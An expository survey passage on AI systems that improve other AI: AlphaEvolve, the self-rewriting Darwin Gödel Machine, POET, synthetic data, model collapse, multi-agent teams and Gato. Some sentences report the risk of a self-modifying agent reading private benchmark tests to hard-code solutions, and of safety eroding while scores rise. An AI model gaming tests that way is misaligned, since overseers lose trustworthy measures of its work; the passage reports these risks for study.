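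The user decides what the system may change and what counts as better, so the same loop can serve very different problems. Mathematicians have used it to search for new constructions, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. The loop can also produce learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary on DAIR.AI's teaching site, describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find VAD-CFR, a method for learning to play games such as poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. According to the summary, the new algorithms outperformed the best existing ones.

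AlphaEvolve's best-known results are faster components. Google Cloud reports that it sped up an important kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Making code 23% faster reduces its running time by about 19%, so this kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. The kernel multiplies matrices, and doing the same multiplication faster doesn't make the finished model more capable. Google could use the saved time for further training, but this would add only about 1%.

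Google Cloud also credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule deals with machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have processor time to spare. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, and the chip designers checked that the circuit still worked. These results are useful at Google's scale and come from systems in actual use, but the figures are the company's own and measure improvement only on the systems the search was meant to improve.

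AlphaEvolve can use the same outer algorithm for scheduling, circuit design and encryption, but each problem needs its own evaluator and its own search. The rule it finds for scheduling doesn't help it design a circuit.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) criticises systems like Google's AlphaEvolve for relying on closed models and heavy computation, and offers an open-source alternative. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This shows that other researchers can reach many of the same results without AlphaEvolve, but it doesn't show which search is better, because the two systems ran with different budgets.

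### A coding agent that rewrites itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies a similar search to the searching agent's own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

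The agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. The model's parameters never change. The first agent had a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement.
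3. The parent edits a copy of its own scaffold to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few descendants. An agent with score α and *n* working children gets the weight

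w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of all the weights. For example, an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it. This gives weak agents a chance to lead somewhere better. In the main run, the lineage of the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

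Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real problems in Python software, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications and OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises. The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

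| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive was essential, but self-improvement accounts for only part of the headline 30-point gain on SWE-bench, because a search in which the original agent made every change still gained 19 points. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that the cheaper version's progress had tapered off, but they did not test it with an equal budget.

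The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to rewrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

Some of the gain was overfitting to the test tasks. The evolved agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). The search favours agents that happen to suit those 50 tasks, so their scores on them overstate their ability. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% may be too high for the same reason, because it comes from a subset also used in the search. A more direct risk was that o1 could read SWE-bench's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modified code for hard-coded solutions and found none.

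Their transfer tests are a better guide to competence. Each row below changes one thing from the original search:

| What changed | Benchmark | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is now Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Model is now o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Model is now Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Model is now Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |
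| Agent evolved on SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to other models and to Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot lost nearly all its advantage with a different model and helped only a little on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues take even the gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points as evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences that small could easily be noise. Transfer between programming languages went better. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on exercises in all the languages.

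Polyglot scores also depend heavily on the frozen model. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the original scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than o3-mini scored after 80 rounds of self-modification. On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simple scaffold but far better in the evolved one. A good scaffold can therefore bring out ability that a model already has, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their method can achieve. They suggest that a later version might rewrite its own training script and so change the model too.

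All of these tests involve programming. They are evidence of broader coding ability, at least for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, but not of improvement at anything else.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems changed how the search picks parents and what it may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search with a measure based on an agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This suits a search in which a poor agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-agent modifies its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand.

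The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its procedure for picking parents or its instructions for proposing improvements, which people had set. Hyperagents, a successor from 2026, makes the modification procedure itself editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this change and credits it with gains across several domains.

Improving the way an agent modifies itself could matter most outside programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself, which is reasonable because self-modification is a coding task. But an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, won't necessarily get better at rewriting its own software. This is less of a problem if the agent can also improve how it makes modifications. Gains across domains are closer to wider competence than anything the Darwin Gödel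 Machine demonstrated. However, the Polyglot result suggests that researchers should compare such gains with what a newer model achieves in a plain scaffold.

### The need for an automatic score

All of these systems depend on a score that a computer can calculate, because they test far more candidates than people could judge. AutoML-Zero tested at least 2,000 programs per second on each processor core, or more than 170 million a day. Language models propose far fewer candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine created only 80 new agents in a run, but on SWE-bench about half of them could edit code and were tested on at least 60 tasks each. Without automatic tests, people would have had to check well over 2,000 attempted repairs. Even with them, evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

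The score must also reward small improvements. If every imperfect program scored zero, evolution could not select the better ones, and the search would be no better than guessing.

Running time, prediction error, game points and software tests meet these conditions. The conditions exclude work whose value only becomes clear through expert judgement or slow experiments, such as an explanation that helps students understand or a treatment whose effects take years to appear. A program can still use a stand-in, such as another model's rating of the explanation, but the search will then improve whatever the stand-in measures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Intelligence for Scientific Discovery*, argue that scientific work needs several kinds of feedback, including laboratory results and human judgement, whereas evolutionary methods typically use a single number. Laboratory feedback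 is expensive, so a search that depends on it can run far fewer trials.

Even where an automatic score is possible, finding the right one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often worked out the details of what they wanted only after seeing early results. Much of the human work had moved from writing the program to specifying what a good program would do. Mistakes in that specification can build up in a system that modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the system worse in that respect while its score rises.

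An automatic score can encourage breadth only across the tasks it includes. AutoML-Zero found a learning algorithm when it scored programs on many tasks, but only a memorised answer when it scored them on one. DiscoRL's rule improved as the team added environments. Nobody has a formula for general competence that could replace a collection of tasks, so people must keep finding tasks that a computer can grade. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the system is no longer tied to one fixed objective. This would require some way to judge whether the new tasks were worth learning.

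## AI that supplies data, feedback and partners to other AI

In the enrichment half of AI-powered AI, one AI can supply another with partners, practice tasks, training text or judgements of its answers. One example is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built at Uber in 2019. Triguero and colleagues call POET a prime example of generating environments to make a model more general. A system that keeps producing new tasks needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep, and POET has one.

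### Programs that set their own tasks

POET's agents were simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. It started with one easy course and one untrained walker, then repeated four steps:

1. Copy some of the courses whose walkers do well, with random changes such as wider gaps.
2. Discard copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefer those that differ most from earlier courses.
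3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. Try the walkers on each other's courses, and replace a course's walker if another does better there.

The last step matters because a walker that learned to crouch on one course may unexpectedly do better on another course than the walker that trained there. Wang and colleagues found that POET solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. Training on a hand-made sequence of gradually harder courses also failed on the most difficult ones. But POET produces specialists, each matched to its own course, and all of them only walk, so the improvement is limited to one domain.

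*Absolute Zero*, a method from 2025, applies a similar idea to a language model. As *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes it, one model both proposes tasks and solves them, and learns from both. The tasks are about short programs, so a computer can run the code to check that a task is valid and find the right answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists three families of task, for deduction, abduction and induction. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, with the input 4 and the output 9:

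- In deduction, the model sees the program and the 4, and must work out the 9.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 9, and must find an input that gives it.
- In induction, it sees pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write the program.

The proposer's reward for a new task is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but the reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875. Like POET's filter, this reward keeps the tasks near the edge of what the learner can do.

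The developers reported gains in mathematics as well as programming, although the model had practised only on code. This is some evidence of transfer, but only between fields where a computer can check the answers. The name overstates the independence from human data, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text in pretraining. The first research question in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* is whether self-play adds reasoning that the original model lacked. A higher score can't settle this, because the original model might solve the same problems if given many attempts. In that case, practice has made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

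### Text and judgements from another model

A language model can write training text from scratch or rephrase existing documents, for example by turning a web page into a list of questions and answers. Rephrasing takes its content from something a person wrote, so the model needs less knowledge of its own.

In *distillation*, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". A human label for a film review might say only "positive", whereas a teacher might give probabilities of 0.80 for positive, 0.15 for mixed and 0.05 for negative. Training then minimises

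−Σ p_teacher · log p_student

summed over the possible answers, which pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns which wrong answers are nearly right as well as which answer is best. With language models, developers often skip the probabilities and train the student on text that the teacher has written, including its worked reasoning.

In its report on the R1 reasoning model (2025), DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a model of 32 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after training on R1's worked solutions, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning instead. Distillation can pass on an ability with little compute, but another model must have acquired the ability first.

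AI feedback replaces human judgement instead of human writing. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. They then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score *r*, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons used to train the reward model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic gave the judging model a set of written principles and used its choices instead of human ones to train for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

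AI comparisons cost far less than human ones, which makes training cheaper. But the judge's biases enter the reward, so if the judge favours long answers, the trained model will write long answers. Comparisons also mostly select among things the model can already do, so they are unlikely to make it competent in new fields.

### How much of the training text should be synthetic

Developers already pretrain some models on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two large controlled studies varied the share of synthetic text and reached different conclusions about the best amount.

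Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a model of about 7 billion parameters to rephrase web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, and to write new "textbooks". The main experiments used 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, across a varied collection of documents.

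Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, though their finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

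Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that the best share of synthetic data was much higher. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, varying the synthetic share across models from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. A model with 1.7 billion parameters generated the synthetic data by rewriting educational web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials or lists of common questions. The average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 15.1 to a plateau of about 16.8 between 60% and 80%, and was still 16.7 at 90%.

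Much of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different measures. To get a low loss on varied documents, a model must predict all kinds of writing, including the kinds that rephrasing removes. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions, and much of the rephrased text consists of questions and answers. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the educational web pages alone gave an average of 11.8, so about two thirds of the total gain came with the first 10% of synthetic text. Such a large effect from such a small share suggests that the model was partly learning the format of the tests. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmarks.

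The individual scores below come from an equal mix of synthetic and web text, averaged over the four formats. The comparison is with DCLM, the best of the ordinary web collections they tried:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Web text only | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Finding answers in a passage | 42.6 | 59.7 |
| ARC (Easy) | School science | 15.3 | 22.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 13.8 | 16.8 |
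| MMLU Redux | General knowledge | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in everyday scenes | 9.3 | 7.8 |

SQuAD alone accounts for about half the gain in the average score, and common-sense performance got slightly worse. Synthetic text therefore changed what the model was good at more than it raised its general ability.

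Using a stronger generator didn't help much. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 produced slightly less useful data than the 1-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion, though one with 3 billion was worse. In one test by Niklaus and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator raised the average score of a 6.2-billion-parameter model from 13.4 to 18.6. The generator was too small to pass on superior knowledge, so the benefit must have come mainly from presenting existing knowledge in a form easier to learn from.

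Models learned more from mathematics problems written by SmolLM2 than from those written by Qwen 3, even though only 57% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety of SmolLM2's data. Out of 10,000 problems from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated slightly less synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite for runs of about a trillion tokens, where the best share of synthetic text was 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The larger model's optimum could be higher, since 25% was the highest share tested. The alternative in these runs was to repeat the same real text, from which a model learns less each time, so a developer with plenty of fresh web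 text has less need for synthetic text.

### Model collapse

The loss of variety could build up if each model learned from the previous model's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this *model collapse* in 2023. A simple example, the normal distribution (bell curve), can show how it works.

Start with a normal distribution, draw 100 samples from it, and fit a new normal distribution to the samples. Then draw 100 samples from the new distribution, fit again, and carry on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this variance comes out slightly too small. For *n* samples,

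expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 samples, the variance is expected to shrink by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs with high variance pull the average up. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in the variance formula keeps the expected variance at its original value, but about three in four runs still end with less variance than they started with.

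In a language model, the equivalent of the narrowing bell curve is the loss of rare words, unusual facts and uncommon styles. These rarely appear in the generated text, so the next model is trained on even fewer examples of them.

The bell curve narrows because each generation throws away all earlier data. Suppose instead that 100 real measurements stay in the pool and every new fit uses them along with 100 generated samples. The variance of the real measurements now contributes half of the result each time, and in expectation

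new variance ≈ 0.5 × real variance + 0.498 × old variance

This settles within half a percent of the real variance and stays there, however many generations follow. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in trained models, including language models. Performance got steadily worse when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data.

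Some researchers have argued that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training and found no such harm from rephrased text, but they did find it with generated textbooks, which raised the loss in many areas. One round can't show how errors compound over many, but these results fit the bell-curve example, because rephrased pages still carry information from real ones. The risk of collapse gives developers strong reason to keep human text in the training data, but little reason to avoid synthetic text altogether.

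### Learning new behaviours without losing old ones

A similar problem arises in *continual learning*, where a model must learn a new task after the data for earlier tasks has been discarded. Ordinary training on the new task often erases what the model learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

In a model with a single parameter, *w*, the first task might require *w* = 2 and the second *w* = −1. Training on the second task changes *w* to −1, and the model loses the first skill because nothing in the second task's data helps preserve it.

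A large network has many parameters, and the old task may depend strongly on only some of them. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, takes advantage of this by minimising

L_new(w) + λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Parameters that the old task hardly uses can still change freely. But the method can't resolve a direct conflict between tasks. With the single parameter, minimizing the sum of a new-task loss of (w + 1)² and a penalty of (w − 2)² gives w = 0.5, which is wrong for both tasks.

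Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on a series of Atari games with a method that preserved its old skills much better than ordinary training, though it still didn't match a separate network for each game. Another remedy is to mix real or generated examples of the old tasks into the new training data. These methods preserve the range of skills a model already has and avoid retraining it from scratch, but new skills still come from the new tasks.

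*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions that behave differently. MAP-Elites, a well-known version, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution found for each cell. In a grid of walking styles, a cell might hold the fastest gait that rests mainly on the left legs. The search changes a stored solution at random, finds which cell the result belongs in, and keeps it if it is better than the one already there. AlphaEvolve similarly keeps the best short program and the best long one.

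Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used this method in 2015 to give a six-legged robot thousands of gaits, all found in simulation. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few promising gaits and found one that worked within about two minutes. Triguero and colleagues expect such collections to help with unseen tasks that are not radically different from earlier ones. The robot fits that description because it coped with a new injury while its task was still walking.

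### Choosing what to label

In *active learning*, a model starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It repeatedly picks examples from the pool, asks a person for the answers, and trains on them. The usual way to pick is by uncertainty, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If a model gives a film review a 50% chance of being positive, the entropy of its prediction is 1 bit. For a second review with a 90% chance, it is 0.47 bits. A method that selects examples by entropy would choose the first review for labeling, because its label should improve the model more. Other methods choose examples that differ from one another, to avoid labeling near-duplicates.

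The standard to beat is random choice, which costs nothing to compute. Results with pretrained models are mixed:

- Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they chose by uncertainty. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.
- Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) tested many methods on questions about images, with five models and four datasets, and none beat random choice. The methods kept selecting questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as ones that needed outside knowledge.
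- Katerina Margatina and colleagues (2023) chose worked examples to put in a large language model's prompt. Examples similar to the new question beat random ones, but choosing by uncertainty did poorly.

Choosing examples by uncertainty therefore helps when the model can learn from the answer, but it wastes labels on examples that are confusing or impossible. These experiments are several years old, and they don't show that active learning generally beats random choice for large models. Where active learning works, it reduces the number of labels needed for a known task. Triguero and colleagues hope that it will also lead to their "advanced" systems, but a model can only request help at the right moments if it has a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

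### Several agents against one

Cooperation between models could widen competence if each model covered for another's weaknesses. The agents here are again language models with tools, such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every system the same tools and instructions and tested four kinds of team:

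- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together.
- A centralised team has one agent that assigns work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem with each other.
- A hybrid team has a central agent but also lets the others exchange messages.

The table gives average success rates and the change relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
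|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst's questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

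Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did best on work that could be split into parts. For a question about a company, one agent could read the official filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and used its budget on messages.

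Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimated effects, and the estimate for the number of agents, 0.040, has a 95% range of −0.074 to 0.155. Since the range includes zero, the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The benchmark results fit the rule only loosely, because the best team gained more on Workbench, where a single agent was well above the threshold, than on Terminal-Bench, where it was well below.

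A further difficulty is that teams tend to use more computation. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that a team should have to beat the best single agent at the same total cost, including communication. If a message has *m* tokens, one agent must write them and another must read them, which costs about 2*m*. For a chain with *L* handoffs in which each agent uses *x* tokens, the total is roughly

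(L + 1)x + 2mL

If five agents use 1,000 tokens each and pass on messages of 200 tokens, the total is 6,600 tokens, including 1,600 for communication. A fair comparison is with one agent that can use 6,600 tokens on the problem.

Token use per agent can hide growth in a team's total use. In tests of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

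*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team given the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, two agents that debate, averaged 38.0%.

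Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members pass on. Since the messages come from *C*,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. A summary of a document can't say more about the answer than the document does. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees, which real models don't do with long or cluttered inputs. Tran and Kiela accordingly expect teams to catch up when the input becomes hard to use. They also warn that Google's Gemini models don't keep closely to a requested budget. A single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning early, while a team produced more reasoning over several calls, so an apparently equal test could favour the team.

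In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with another model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. Each team shared a token limit based on how many tokens the single agent used. The experiment used six models and about 7,950 conversations. In the main analysis, which covered four of the models, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95% range of 12 to 44 points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

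A fault in this team makes the size of its loss hard to generalise. The planning agent never saw the exact descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of its change orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi preregistered their plan and disclosed the fault, but they did not rerun the full experiment with a repaired team. A better team would probably lose by less, but a gain like the one in finance would still need a test at equal cost.

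## One model for many tasks: multi-task learning and foundation models

Agents in a team spend tokens telling each other what they have found out. A single model that learns several tasks can share knowledge among them through its parameters instead. In *multi-task learning*, developers train one model on all the tasks at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_N L_N(θ)

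Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Lᵢ is the loss on task *i*, and wᵢ sets how much that task counts. For example, in robotics, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) used weights of 1.0 for moving robot arms, 1.0 for navigation and 0.1 for predicting text, so that the model would mostly learn to act while keeping its language ability.

The model in the earlier example judges a film review's sentiment and names the film's genre. Its early layers turn the review into a list of numbers, called the *shared representation*, and two small output layers use that list to give the two answers. Training on genre pushes the early layers to record that a review is about a horror film. The sentiment layer can then learn that "terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a cartoon.

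### When tasks interfere

Sharing parameters across tasks can also make a model worse at one of them. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the steps that would reduce loss fastest are (1, 0) for task 1 and (−2, 1) for task 2. If the tasks are weighted equally, the training update is the sum of these steps, (−1, 1). This update lowers the first parameter, which increases task 1's loss.

A small step helps a task if its dot product with the task's preferred step is positive. The combined step (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1 with task 1's preferred step, (1, 0), and 3 with task 2's, (−2, 1), so task 2 gains while task 1 loses. Different weights can fix this. If task 1 has a weight of 2.25 and task 2 keeps a weight of 1, the combined step becomes (0.25, 1), and the dot products are 0.25 and 0.5. Any weight for task 1 between 2 and 2.5 helps both tasks. But the preferred steps change throughout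 training, and with hundreds of tasks there may be no weights that help them all.

Researchers measure the conflict with *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the two steps divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and here it is about −0.89. *Negative transfer* occurs when a shared model performs worse on a task than a model trained for that task alone. Triguero and colleagues warn that a multi-task model may make more errors than models trained separately for each task.

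### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, an unusually broad multi-task model from DeepMind. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks. In 596 of them it controlled something, such as a character in an Atari game, a simulated walker or a real robot arm that stacked blocks. The other eight were collections of text and images.

The team converted all of Gato's data into tokens so that one network could handle it. They represented words as numbers below 32,000 and sorted each joint reading or motor command into one of 1,024 bins. Gato then learned to predict the next token, although only text and actions counted towards the loss. Many tasks looked alike at the start, so the researchers normally began a test by showing Gato a recording of the task done successfully.

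On a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the performance of a specialist agent, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 control tasks, about three quarters of the total. The specialist agents had also supplied nearly all of its control data, so Gato was mostly imitating other AI systems.

Gato, which was trained on many kinds of tasks, reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so in 44. All of the Atari network's parameters and training went to games, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Gato's other tasks interfered with its Atari play or left too little capacity or training for it. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small enough to control a real robot without delay, and they expected a larger model to do better.

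They tested completely new tasks much less thoroughly. They held four tasks out of training and used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million parameters. A recording of a new task was too long for Gato's input, so they fine-tuned the model on examples of each task instead of just showing it one:

- For balancing a pole and for a simulated assembly job, pretraining on all the data gave the best results.
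- For collecting apples in a maze, pretraining on similar mazes was already enough, and the other data added nothing.
- For an Atari boxing game, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any pretrained one.

In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the full Gato model to stack a blue block on a green one. During pretraining, the robot had only stacked red on blue. With 500 demonstrations, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained from scratch on the new task. Gato could therefore learn some new tasks from less data, but these tests don't show that it could do a new task without training on it.

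### One model for many robots

Robots are a good test of joint training because data from any one robot are scarce and expensive, which makes sharing data between robots attractive. But robots differ in their arms, legs and cameras, so what works for one may fail on another. Researchers call a robot's physical form its *embodiment*, and they call training one model on several embodiments *cross-embodiment* learning.

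Much of this work started from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023). It pooled 60 datasets from 21 institutions, with over a million recorded episodes from 22 embodiments, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026). On four of five small datasets, the jointly trained model beat the method other researchers had developed for that dataset. On the large datasets, joint training helped only with a bigger model. Both results make sense if joint training supplies data that small datasets lack but also uses some of the network's capacity.

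Google DeepMind found a similar pattern with three robots in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had training data for. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from the others' data. ALOHA, a two-armed robot with plenty of data, gained much less until the team added a training method designed to align the movements of different robots.

Averages can hide what happens to individual robots. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained 16 simulated robots to walk, both separately and with one joint model. They used recordings of expert walking and then a poorer set, 70% of which came from early in training, before the robots could walk well. The table gives the reward for five of the robots and the average for all 16:

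| Robot | Legs | Expert data, separate | Expert data, joint | Poor data, separate | Poor data, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
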